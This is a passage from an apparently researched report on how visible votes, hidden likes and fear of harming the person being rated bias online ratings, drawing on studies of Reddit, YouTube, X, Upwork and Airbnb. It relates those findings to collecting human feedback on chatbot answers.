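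| Site | Items | After a fake upvote | After a fake downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed news site | 101,281 comments | +25% | No lasting change |
| Reddit | 93,019 posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit | 96,486 comments | No significant change | −37% |

The Reddit results for comments are almost the reverse of the earlier ones. The upvote had little effect on average, and later voters did not offset the downvote.

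The way Reddit displays comments probably explains much of this. Reddit puts higher-scoring posts further up the page, where more people see them, and most votes are upvotes. Glenski and Weninger therefore attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility, not to readers liking them more. Reddit also shows only 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one downvote could push a comment out of sight. On the unnamed site, comments appeared in chronological order, so a vote couldn't move them.

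The averages also depend heavily on a few very popular items. At least half the posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never got a vote. Some of the tests that compare whole distributions detected a positive effect of fake upvotes on comments, so it would be too strong to conclude that there was none. Together, the experiments give good evidence that early votes change later scores, but they don't provide a single percentage that applies elsewhere.

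In a survey that Glenski and Weninger describe, Reddit users said social influence from other people's votes had little effect on how they voted. Asking raters whether they copied anyone is therefore unlikely to reveal whether earlier ratings influenced them.

### How the same songs became hits and flops

A small early advantage can also determine which items succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

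All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads. If quality alone had determined success, the same songs should have won in every world, but the winners differed. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) write in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* that almost any song of average quality could become a hit.

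In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

Music Lab is a good parallel for data on taste because there was no correct answer. It is a looser parallel for side-by-side comparisons, because visitors could choose which songs to play, whereas a paid rater normally has to read both answers. A high count therefore brought a song more listeners as well as more approval.

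### When early errors fade

*When Sheep Shop* (2018) examined the effect of early ratings by comparing ratings of the same beers on the two most prominent beer-rating websites. Some beers happened to get a very high first rating on one site and a very low one on the other. Since the beer was the same, later differences between the sites were unlikely to reflect quality. The next five ratings were about half a standard deviation higher on the site with the high first rating, and the effect lasted until the beer had 20 or more reviews.

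Twenty reviews would be few for a famous beer but many for a chatbot's answer, which may get only a handful of ratings before a developer uses them.

A large number of ratings doesn't guarantee recovery either. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, studied this with a mathematical model and simulations, without new data from real raters. In their model, a person who sees an average rating of $x$ gives the rating

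$$R = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda) r,$$

where $r$ is the rating she would have given alone and $\lambda$ is how much she is influenced, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If everyone has the same $\lambda$ below 1, the average eventually reaches the value it would have had without any influence. Early errors fade because every new rating contains some independent opinion. People can even differ in $\lambda$, as long as those differences are unrelated to their private opinions.

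The displayed average becomes biased when people with one opinion are easier to sway than people with another. Suppose half the raters privately give an answer 9 out of 10 and ignore the average. The other half privately give it 5 but are easily influenced, with $\lambda = 0.8$. The true average is 7, but over time the displayed average settles at about 8.3, because the first group keeps giving 9 while the second mostly repeats what it sees. The second group then gives about 7.7, which averaged with 9 keeps the displayed score at about 8.3. This final average doesn't depend on who voted first, so waiting for more ratings doesn't remove the bias.

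The size of the error can differ between items, so a worse answer could end up ranked above a better one.

Kontalexi and colleagues also let people's susceptibility depend on how far the displayed average was from their own opinion. In some cases, especially when raters were sharply divided, the average could then settle at either of two values. In one set of simulations, the average from the same 10,000 raters settled at one or the other depending only on the order they voted in. The simulations show that this can happen, but not how often it does on real platforms.

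### When other people's answers help

Seeing others' answers can also improve judgement. Lorenz and colleagues are often cited for the opposite conclusion, but their results are less one-sided than their paper's title.

In one experiment, 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions, such as how many murders Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. They earned money for accurate estimates, so they had no financial reason to match the others, unlike raters under consensus scoring.

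When students saw other students' answers, their own answers became more similar, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Their agreement was therefore a misleading sign of accuracy. The students also became more confident, with little reason. Their answers clustered so tightly that the truth was more often near the edge of the range or outside it.

Individual students, however, probably did benefit. An identity from statistics shows why:

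$$\text{group error} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}.$$

Group error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the answers. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16. Their average is 11, so the group error is 1. Their individual squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26, and the diversity is 25. If they see each other's guesses and both switch to 11, the group error is still 1, but the average individual squared error falls from 26 to 1. Farrell (2011) reanalyzed the Zurich data and confirmed that individual errors had fallen.

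Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that seeing other people's estimates can also make a group more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. In networks of 40 people where everyone had the same number of contacts, participants gave an estimate, saw the average of their contacts' estimates, and revised their own twice. The error of the group's average fell by 10%, and the average individual error fell by 23%. People whose first guesses were worse tended to revise them more, so the better guesses gained influence. When Becker later tried the approach on financial forecasts, individuals still became more accurate, but the group average did not measurably improve.

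The result also depended on how evenly contacts were distributed. In networks where one person had many more contacts than the others, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. A manager who reacts first to a chatbot's answer in a busy channel might have a similar effect. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect of having a few dominant people depended on how the group's first estimates were spread.

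In both the Zurich and the 2017 experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing anyone else's. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt's main article, argues that social information turns from helpful to harmful when people skip this step. When thumbs ratings are visible, users usually skip it, because they can see the count before forming a view.

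### Reviewers who didn't follow the first speaker

The largest randomised test to find no herding also began with independent answers. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) studied reviewers for ICML, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 on their own before discussing it. The researchers chose 1,544 papers on which the reviewers disagreed and the decision looked close. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for about half of these papers, and the most negative reviewer for the rest.

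The requests worked fairly well. The reviewers who opened discussions in the positive group had given an average score of 4.03, compared with 2.76 in the negative group. The positive group had a lower acceptance rate, 21% against 25%, though the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.122$). If the first speaker had swayed the others, the positive group's rate should have been higher. Average scores changed by about the same tiny amount in both groups.

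This is good evidence that speaking first gave reviewers little or no extra influence. It is weaker evidence against herding in the broader sense of moving towards ratings one has seen. Reviewers could read one another's reviews before anyone opened the discussion, so the first message may have added little new information. Their scores also moved closer together whoever spoke first, with the standard deviation for a paper falling by about 0.2 from an initial 1.1.

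Agreement reached in this way may not show that the ratings are reliable. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of medical care by Hofer and colleagues (2000), in which discussion made two reviewers of the same case agree more with each other, but not with other pairs who had discussed it separately. A developer who measured the quality of labels by how often raters agreed could overestimate it if the raters had seen one another's answers.

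### Why choosing between two answers is worse

People who estimate a number can compromise, but people who choose between two options can only keep their choice or switch. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, illustrate the difference with a team deciding whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it for less. At first the team's average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% vote to buy. After discussion the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the true cost. Yet 80% now vote to buy, because some members who had correctly estimated less than $100,000 have moved towards the average and raised their estimates above that price.

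Their experiment tested the simpler case in which people share only their votes, as they might in a labelling tool that showed other workers' choices. Groups of 20 answered questions such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. They then saw how the others had voted and could change their answers. As in Zurich, participants earned money for accurate answers.

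Of the 33 groups that started with a correct majority, 27 became more accurate and none became less accurate. The share of correct votes in these 33 groups rose by 9.3 percentage points on average. Of the 26 groups that started with a wrong majority, 17 became less accurate and 4 became more accurate. The share of correct votes in these 26 groups fell by 6.3 percentage points on average.

This happened even though people who were wrong revised their answers more often than people who were right (about 21% compared with 13%). In the estimation experiments, a difference like that was enough to improve the group's average. Here it wasn't, because people rarely leave a majority. Most of those who switched had been in the minority, so the larger side tended to grow whether or not it was right.

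Preferences may have no wrong answer, but the size of the majority still matters. In one group, 53% initially chose the wrong answer, and Becker and colleagues note that the vote could have gone the other way if one person had failed to answer. After the participants saw the votes, the majority grew to 74%. If people comparing two chatbot answers behaved similarly, showing them the votes could turn a near-tie into an apparently clear preference for whichever answer was slightly ahead.

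## What happened when platforms hid likes and dislikes?

After YouTube hid the number of dislikes on its videos, people clicked dislike less often, and the drop was probably largest on videos that had been getting many dislikes. After X hid the names of people who like posts, likes on posts from controversial accounts barely changed. The X result is weaker evidence than it looks, because authors could still see who liked their posts and many users didn't know about the change.

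These cases involve real clicks on working products, which is an advantage over surveys. But YouTube and X each made the change for everyone, so researchers had no unaffected group of users to compare with. Users also weren't rating AI outputs.

| Change | What the platform hid | From whom | What stayed visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2019 test | Number of likes | Other users, and the person who posted unless they clicked through | The list of likers, to the person who posted |
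| YouTube, November 2021 | Number of dislikes | Everyone but the video's creator | The dislike button and the number of likes |
| X, June 2024 | Names of likers | Everyone but the post's author | The number of likes |

### YouTube's own experiment

In 2021, YouTube stopped showing viewers how many dislikes a video had, so the total could no longer sway later viewers. This did not make disliking more anonymous, because viewers had never been able to see who disliked a video. According to YouTube (2021), creators could still look up the exact number, and dislikes still affected the recommendations of the viewer who gave them.

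The company wanted to reduce "dislike attacks", in which people try to drive up the dislike count on a creator's videos. Earlier that year it had tested hiding the count, and it reported that viewers who couldn't see it were less likely to join an attack. It also reported that attacks were more common on smaller channels.

In its announcement, YouTube gave no figures for either finding. It didn't say how many viewers took part, how it distinguished an attack from a video that many people sincerely disliked, or what happened to ordinary dislikes. The announcement would still be true if hiding the count had reduced sincere dislikes by the same proportion as attacks.

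In a video quoted by the Prindle Institute (2021), an American ethics institute, a YouTube spokesperson also said that across millions of viewers and videos, the company saw no noticeable difference in viewership between people who could see the dislike count and people who couldn't. This result is about total viewing, which can stay the same even if people watch different videos. Someone who can't see that most viewers disliked a repair tutorial, for example, may watch it instead of a better one. YouTube acknowledged that some people had used the count to decide what to watch.

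### News videos before and after the change

*The Effect of Hiding Dislikes* (Jung, Salminen and Jansen, 2022) compared 478 videos that a major international news organisation posted in September 2021 with 394 it posted in December. The study counted the likes and dislikes each video received in its first 17 days, by which time videos on that channel usually had 90% of their views.

Total dislikes fell by 54%, from 28,699 to 13,178, and total likes fell by 42%, from 284,068 to 165,874. These percentages exaggerate the change in viewers' behaviour, because there were fewer videos in December and they may have had smaller audiences. Jung and colleagues also report the sums of each video's likes per view and dislikes per view. Dividing the dislike sums by the number of videos gives an average of 2.3 dislikes per 1,000 views in September and 1.9 in December, a fall of about 19%.

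By the same calculation, likes rose from 17.4 to 19.6 per 1,000 views after the change. But Jung and colleagues describe likes as generally lower even after adjusting for views, so a few unusual videos may have pulled the average up. Dislikes fell by both accounts.

This design can show that the numbers changed, but not why. The news was different in December than in September, and the viewers may have been too. Jung and colleagues tried to allow for this by grouping videos by whether their titles were positive, neutral or negative, and the balance shifted away from dislikes in all three groups. They also repeated the analysis on five other channels and found a significant change in all but one of the comparisons. But every channel went through the same change at the same time of year, so adding channels doesn't rule out a seasonal cause.

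The study's statistical test also treats each of about 490,000 clicks as an independent decision. If people follow the crowd, or if one divisive video attracts thousands of dislikes, the clicks aren't independent and the test makes the result look more certain than it is.

Dislikes fell from 9.2% of all reactions to 7.4% after the redesign. Jung and colleagues conclude that, whatever the cause, nobody should compare like and dislike figures from before the redesign with figures from after it. Someone who didn't know about the new design might have concluded that the videos had improved. A developer who removed a visible thumbs-down count from a chatbot and then pooled the old and new ratings could presumably make the same mistake.

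### Dislikes on women's videos

Comparing two groups over the same period removes some of these problems. In *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*, Freimane (2024) compared videos by women with videos by men that had trended on YouTube in the United States and Canada. YouTube hid dislike counts on its website from 10 November 2021 but kept supplying them to software developers for another 34 days, so Freimane could see how people voted after the counts were hidden.

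Before the change, women's videos received 29 dislikes for every 1,000 likes, compared with 21 for men's. Afterwards, the figure fell to 15 for women's videos and stayed at 21 for men's.

Freimane then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a quiet week on YouTube. After adjusting for each video's views, age and topic, dislikes on women's videos fell by about 21% relative to dislikes on men's videos. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third.

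Women and men tend to make different videos, which might explain the original gap. To check, Freimane trained a statistical model on men's videos from before the change and used it to predict how many dislikes each woman's video would have received if a man had made it. With this prediction included, the relative fall was 24%. The check is imperfect because the predictions were based on the number of likes and comments. If people who attacked a video also left comments, the predictions would have attributed some of the attack to unpopular content.

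The fall was larger among the most disliked videos. At the 90th percentile, dislikes on women's videos fell by 35% relative to men's. That fits the idea that a high count attracted more dislikes and that hiding it stopped some pile-ons.

Men's videos lost their public counts too, so the comparison measures only the extra fall in dislikes on women's videos. If hiding the count had reduced everyone's dislikes by a tenth, the comparison would not have shown it. In a simple before-and-after comparison like Jung's, Freimane estimated that dislikes on men's videos fell by 4 to 6% after adjusting for views, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Trending videos also come mostly from popular channels, while YouTube says that attacks are more common on small ones, so the effect could be larger on small channels.

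### Which dislikes disappeared?

Some of the missing dislikes may have been sincere. Freimane lists four reasons to click the button: to join an attack, to get better recommendations, to tell the creator something, and to warn other viewers. Viewers who want better recommendations or want to tell the creator something still have reason to click when the count is hidden. Those who want to warn others do not, because other viewers will never see the warning.

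Suppose 100 people dislike a misleading video about tax. Forty want fewer videos like it, thirty want to warn others, and thirty are joining in because the number is already high. If the platform hid the count, only the first 40 might still click dislike. Half of the 60 missing dislikes would have been sincere judgements of the video, but the data would not show which half.

A visible total can therefore distort votes, but it can also motivate people to vote. Hiding the total on optional thumbs buttons could make the remaining ratings more independent, but it could also leave out people who would have voted to warn others.

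### Instagram and the first like

In 2019, Instagram began a test that hid the number of likes on posts. Users in the test couldn't see the totals on other people's posts and had to click through to see the totals on their own, according to Bird & Bird's *What a future without social media likes could mean for industry*. Creators could still open a list of the people who had liked a post, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Instagram Likes Disappearing* explains, so likes were still not anonymous to the person who posted.

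The National's *Can social media platforms reverse the psychological effect* reports that Instagram later let each user choose whether to hide like counts. This makes the effect of hiding them harder to study, because people who choose to hide likes probably differ from people who don't.

Research on the test has mostly examined how people feel when they receive likes. In *Hiding Instagram Likes*, Wallace and Buil asked 280 American users to imagine receiving more or fewer likes and measured their loneliness and negative feelings, so the study offers little evidence about how people decide what to like. The artist Ben Grosser disputes Instagram's suggestion that likes don't matter much. In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he writes that users of his browser extensions, which hide like counts, report feeling less anxious and less competitive. But they chose to install the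 extensions, so they may have been unusually bothered by the counts to begin with.

An experiment on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, gives better evidence about the effect of the likes themselves. Shan Huang and Song Lin randomly showed users ads with no likes, one like, or all the likes the ad had collected so far. The experiment covered 82 ads and more than 5.5 million views, according to HKUST (2025), Lin's university. Showing a single like raised both the like rate and the click rate by nearly one percentage point, which is a large increase because few people respond to ads at all.

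Showing more than one like on an ad led people to like it more often, but not to click on it more often. Huang and Lin (2026), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, explain the difference by distinguishing informational from normative influence. The first like seems to have supplied most of the information, and later ones mainly encouraged people to add another.

That makes the number of likes a poor guide to interest once a few people have voted. An ad showing 40 likes could collect more new likes than an ad showing one, even if the same number of people wanted to know more about the product. If chatbot users behaved the same way, a visible tally of thumbs-up would inflate the ratings of already popular answers. Rating ads is unusual, though, and people may think harder about an answer they asked for.

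### X hides the names

Unlike YouTube and Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) kept the count and hid the names. From 12 June 2024, users could no longer look through the posts someone else had liked on that person's profile. Posts still showed how many likes they had, and the author could still see who had liked them, according to Fortune's *X will no longer let you see who ‘liked’ your posts* (2024).

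A like on X is therefore still a rating that the person who posted can see. When a user likes a politician's post, the politician can see that she liked it, but her employer can't.

On the day X hid users' likes from others, its owner, Elon Musk, announced a "massive increase in likes" and posted a screenshot of the company's figures. Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024) reports that users replied that the extra likes probably came from bots or went to pornography or posts complaining about the change. One afternoon's figures couldn't establish the effect of hiding likes. X also showed users a message that day saying that liking more posts would improve their feeds, which might have raised the number of likes by itself.

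A more careful analysis covered 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, with more than 324 million likes in total. The researchers expected that making likes private would increase their number most where a public like could embarrass someone. They therefore compared likes on posts by politicians, political influencers, extremists and adult-content creators with likes on posts by actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after.

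Their estimate of the effect is a ratio of two ratios:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{risky}_{\text{after}} / \text{risky}_{\text{before}}}{\text{safe}_{\text{after}} / \text{safe}_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

Here "risky" and "safe" stand for the average number of likes on posts from the two kinds of account. If average likes rose from 1,000 to 1,100 on safe posts and from 1,000 to 1,111 on risky posts, the effect would be 0.01, or 1%. The researchers also found an effect of 1%, with a 95% interval from −2.3% to +4.4%, so the data are compatible with no effect.

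### How much could the X analysis have missed?

The researchers went further and argued that the true effect was practically zero. Before this test, they decided that a change of less than 1% in either direction would be too small to matter, and they noted that each weekly estimate fell within those limits. But an equivalence test supports their conclusion only if the whole range of plausible values fits within the limits, and the range for the overall effect is more than three times too wide to fit. The posts averaged about 2,100 likes, so this comparison can't rule out an increase of about 90 likes per post.

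The researchers also made a more precise comparison. They compared likes with reposts, which remained public, on the same risky posts. Likes fell by 1% relative to reposts, with an interval from −2.5% to +0.5%. Any increase was therefore probably small, provided that likes and reposts would otherwise have moved together. But in two of the weeks before X made the change, the estimate was already 4 to 5% away from zero, which is larger than most of the effects under discussion.

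Posts by extremists did gain about 6% in likes relative to the safe group, and posts by left-leaning political influencers gained about 13%. But posts by actors, who were supposed to be safe, also gained about 11%, and none of these gains appeared in the comparison with reposts. News events are a likelier explanation than hidden likes for the influencers' gain, since the four weeks included the debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 27 June 2024.

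People could have changed their behaviour even if a precise estimate showed no change in total likes. A small number of very active users and automated accounts produce a large share of the likes on X. If ordinary users gave a fifth of the likes and increased theirs by 10%, the total would rise by only 2%. Some people may also have stopped liking posts because they had done it partly to show their friends whose side they were on. If the likes lost for that reason equalled those added by users who had been cautious about liking posts publicly, the total would stay the same but the likes would come from different people.

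Many users also didn't know that their likes had become private, so they couldn't have reacted to the change. In the researchers' survey of 203 American users of X, about 47% said they first learned of the change from the survey. The researchers looked again at weeks 16 to 19 after the change, when more people could have heard about it, and still found no increase, but their estimate was about as uncertain as before.

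### What X users said they would do

The survey also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various subjects if their likes were public and if their likes were private. The table shows the average change in each person's answer from public to private.

| Posts about | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and border security | +5.1 | +2.8 to +7.5 |
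| Abortion | +4.8 | +1.6 to +8.0 |
| Government corruption | +4.3 | +1.5 to +7.1 |
| Transgender rights | +3.9 | +1.8 to +5.9 |
| Gun control | +3.5 | +0.9 to +6.2 |
| Black Lives Matter | +3.3 | +1.0 to +5.5 |
| Pop culture | +3.7 | +1.1 to +6.2 |
| Art | +1.2 | −1.3 to +3.6 |
| Charities working to end hunger | −0.4 | −2.8 to +2.0 |

The researchers described these as individual changes too small to affect the group's average, because the intervals around the public and private averages overlapped. But the same people answered both questions, so the right test is whether the interval around their average change, which equals the change in the group's average, excludes zero. It does for all six contested topics, so the survey did find a small effect on what people said they would do.

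The rise was also larger where people had more to hide. For questions about an account that posts adult content, the average rose 10 points, from 13 to 23. For accounts about science and charity, the rises were about 2 points and could easily have been due to chance. This fits the survey evidence that an audience matters most on sensitive subjects.

Pop culture doesn't fit the pattern as well, since the change there was slightly larger than for gun control. Perhaps people are embarrassed by the celebrities they like. Or perhaps some participants noticed that the survey asked the same question twice, once with the word "private", and gave a slightly higher number because they thought it was expected. If so, part of the rise on contested topics would also be an artefact.

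The stated changes were large enough that one might expect to see them in real likes. On abortion, a rise of 4.8 points from an average of 35.5 is about 13%. But a point on this scale isn't a like, and people often don't do what they say they would, which is the explanation the researchers favour. Some of the difference could also arise because users didn't know about the change, or because a post's author could still see who liked it. The data don't separate these possibilities.

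### When a platform showed the names instead

Qian, Koh and Zhang, in *From Anonymity to Accountability*, studied a platform that made the reverse change. The platform first hid the usernames of people who liked an article, then began to display them publicly.

Qian and colleagues predicted how people with each motive for liking would respond. People who click because they enjoyed an article should carry on as before. Those who want to build a relationship with the writer should click more, since the writer can now see who they are. People who want to show off their good taste should also click more, while those who worry about looking bad should click less and choose more carefully.

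In fact, users liked fewer articles, and the ones they did like were of higher quality. The worry about looking bad seems to have outweighed the other motives, even though the platform revealed only usernames, which needn't resemble real names. If this carries over to AI feedback, replacing raters' names with consistent, publicly visible nicknames might not be enough to make them candid.

The results may differ from those on X because of who could see the likes and whether users noticed the change. Usernames appearing beside an article are hard to miss, while nearly half of the X users surveyed hadn't known about the change there, even though X had shown users a pop-up message about it. On X, authors could also still see who liked their posts, so anyone who liked posts to please their authors had no reason to behave differently.

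Hiding a count appears to weaken the influence of earlier votes, especially when there are already many. People also appear to cast fewer votes meant to inform others. Hiding names appears to make people somewhat more willing to approve of things they wouldn't want to be associated with, but to make little difference on subjects that embarrass nobody. In the furniture company's team channel, hiding an employee's name from most of her colleagues might help, but not if the colleague who wrote the plan could still see her name.

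## Do people rate more kindly when the one they rate can see it?

People often rate more kindly when the person they rate can see it, especially when a bad rating could lose them work. In one online labour market, more than a quarter of the employers who privately said they would definitely not rehire a worker publicly gave that worker at least 4 stars out of 5. Fear of revenge seems to explain only part of this. When Airbnb stopped people from answering a bad review with another, the share of five-star ratings from guests fell by just one percentage point. Whether people are this kind to computers is much less certain. An experiment from 1999 found that they were, but a similar one in 2023 did not.

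### What an honest bad rating costs

Suppose the furniture company hires a freelancer to photograph its sofas, and the pictures come back dark and blurred. The employee who hired him has several reasons not to say so in a public rating. The freelancer might rate the company badly in return, argue, or refuse to retake the pictures. Other freelancers might notice that she is a strict rater and turn down her next job. Even if she expects no trouble, she may not want to make it harder for him to find work.

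People who don't want to upset the person they're rating can also leave no rating at all. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, a preliminary draft by Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015), reports that the home-rental website Airbnb asked guests why they hadn't left a review. One guest said they "didn't want to have any bad feelings" and that the host had been very welcoming.

A mildly critical rating can do real harm where nearly everyone gets top marks. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver who posted an explanation of the star ratings in his car. Next to four stars he had written, "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". A passenger who thought the ride was fine would presumably read that and give him five.

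Hiding the rater's name helps if she fears revenge, but not if she is reluctant to do harm, because a bad rating hurts the photographer whoever gave it.

### How five stars became normal

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), which analysed about a decade of ratings from a website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The paper doesn't name the site, but *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) identifies it as Upwork.

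When a contract ends, the employer and the worker each have 14 days to rate the other. If both do, the site publishes both ratings at once, so neither can base their rating on the other's. A worker who gets a bad rating can still complain or refuse to work for that employer again.

The average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives the starting share as 32%. Both versions describe this as a six-year rise, although the later one charts it from 2007 to 2016.

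Average ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues could get data, including one for renting homes and a rival labour market. All four had rules to prevent people from basing the ratings they gave on the ratings they received.

### What employers said in private

In April 2013 the site also began asking employers whether they would hire the same worker again for a similar project. It promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers, so Filippas and colleagues could compare these private ratings with the public stars for the same contracts. The last two columns of the table show the public ratings from employers who gave each private answer.

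| Would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Gave 4 stars or more | Gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |

Only about 2% of all ratings paired a private "definitely not" with 4 or more public stars, the clearest contradiction. But about half of the employers who gave a negative answer in private gave at least 4 stars in public. Private praise with a bad public rating almost never happened.

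Some of these employers were probably sincere. Someone might think a worker did a decent job and still prefer to try somebody else next time, and "4 stars, probably not" is a reasonable way to say so. It is harder to think of an innocent explanation for the employers who gave a nearly perfect score to a worker they would definitely not rehire.

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in another version of *Reputation Inflation*, report that 20% of surveyed employers had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Some employers told the site they feared retaliation, and others said they didn't want to harm the worker.

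### How much of the rise was inflation?

Employers may have given more stars because they were happier. Bad workers might have left the site, or better search tools might have led to better matches. To find out, Filippas and colleagues looked at other measures of satisfaction that employers felt less pressure to inflate.

Employers rated contracts both publicly and privately, and from June 2014 the private rating was a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly, so that the two moved apart by 3.5 percentage points. If greater satisfaction alone explained the rise in public ratings, private scores should have risen too.

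The private scores cover too short a period to explain the whole rise, so Filippas and colleagues also used employers' written comments. They trained a statistical model on comments from a short early period to predict how many stars the employer had given. They then used the model to estimate how many stars later comments would have come with under the old standards.

Between the beginning of 2006 and the beginning of 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars. The average predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. The difference is the estimate of rating inflation:

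$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} = \frac{0.61}{0.90} \approx 68\%$$

About a third of the rise therefore seems to reflect happier employers, and two thirds lower standards. A simpler check without a model also suggests that standards fell. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

Comments can become inflated too. One employer described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If employers exaggerate more than they used to, the model overestimates their satisfaction and underestimates rating inflation, which is why Filippas and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound. If satisfied employers began writing blander comments, the model would overestimate inflation instead. Filippas and colleagues found no evidence of this, and training the model on other periods gave similar results.

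The estimate changed a good deal between versions of the study. In 2017, Filippas and colleagues attributed 35–45% of the rise to inflation, and in 2020 they attributed 68%. In the abstract of the journal version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) attribute "much of" the rise to inflation and give no percentage. They are also more cautious about the cause. In the 2020 abstract, they attributed the pressure on raters to a reluctance to harm the seller, but in the published one they say only that they will consider the likely causes. There is good evidence that employers lowered their standards, but not for the exact share of the rise this explains.

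### Why the ratings kept rising

Kindness alone can't explain a rise in ratings, because if employers had always been equally kind, ratings would have started high and stayed there. Filippas and colleagues argue that a given rating does more harm as other ratings rise. Four stars does a worker little harm when a third of contracts end with five, but future employers see it as a warning when 85% do. Employers who would once have readily given four now give five, which makes four rarer and even more damaging.

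They also offer a mathematical model of the choice. After a bad experience, an employer gives a good rating anyway if

$$b \le c \cdot \Delta w.$$

Here $b$ is the value the rater places on telling the truth, and $\Delta w$ is the pay the worker would lose by getting a bad rating instead of a good one. The rater bears a fraction $c$ of that loss herself, as guilt or as trouble from the worker.

Suppose half the workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%, and a successful job is worth 1. If every employer is honest, a bad rating lowers a worker's expected pay by 0.36. An employer with $b = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$ then compares 0.1 with 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, and lies. If almost every employer lies, a good rating is nearly worthless, and a bad one lowers expected pay by only 0.18. The same employer then compares 0.1 with 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, and tells the truth. When employers differ in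 how much they care, the market can settle with some of them honest and others not.

In this model, ratings rise quickly at first and then level off, much as they did on the site. But the model doesn't capture the argument about four stars. It has only two possible ratings, and the harm done by a bad one shrinks as lying spreads, when the argument needs it to grow. (Filippas and colleagues try out other assumptions in an appendix.)

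### When private scores became public

In March 2015 the site began showing each worker's average private score on their profile. This change helps to separate employers' fear of revenge from their reluctance to harm workers. The site updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers who feared only revenge therefore had no reason to change their private scores, but those who didn't want to damage a worker's prospects now had a reason to be generous in private as well.

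Private scores began to rise immediately. Scores predicted from the written comments, which were already public, changed little. Across about 900,000 contracts, the gap between actual and predicted scores widened by 0.13 points. Filippas and colleagues prefer an estimate that compares each employer's scores before and after the change. It shows an immediate rise of 0.07 points and a further 0.011 points a month, or about 0.2 points after a year.

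That isn't much on a scale from 0 to 10, but the average was already above 9. The timing suggests that employers hold back to spare the worker, even when the worker can't find out who they are. The conclusion is weaker because the site made the change for everyone at once, which leaves the comments as the only comparison. Workers may also have started asking employers for a good private score once it affected their income, a possibility that Filippas and colleagues acknowledge.

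For AI feedback, this would mean that hiding a rater's name doesn't always prevent inflated ratings. An employee may rate her colleague's chatbot generously even in an anonymous survey if she knows that a bad average could get the project cancelled. This is an inference from ratings of freelancers to ratings of software, and it depends on her caring about the colleague.

### What Airbnb learned by hiding reviews

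The change on the labour market affected every employer, but Airbnb ran a randomised experiment. Guests and hosts review each other, and before the experiment each review appeared as soon as it was submitted, so the second reviewer could return a compliment or retaliate. In May and June 2014, Airbnb hid reviews from a random group of users until both sides had written one or the review period had ended. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that this led to more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings.

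Guests wrote about 2% more reviews and hosts about 10% more, according to Holtz and Fradkin. Curiosity was probably one reason, since writing a review was now the quickest way to find out what the other person had written. In the appendix to the journal version, Fradkin and colleagues report that guests became 39% more likely to review within a day of their host's review, and hosts 74% more likely to review within a day of their guest's.

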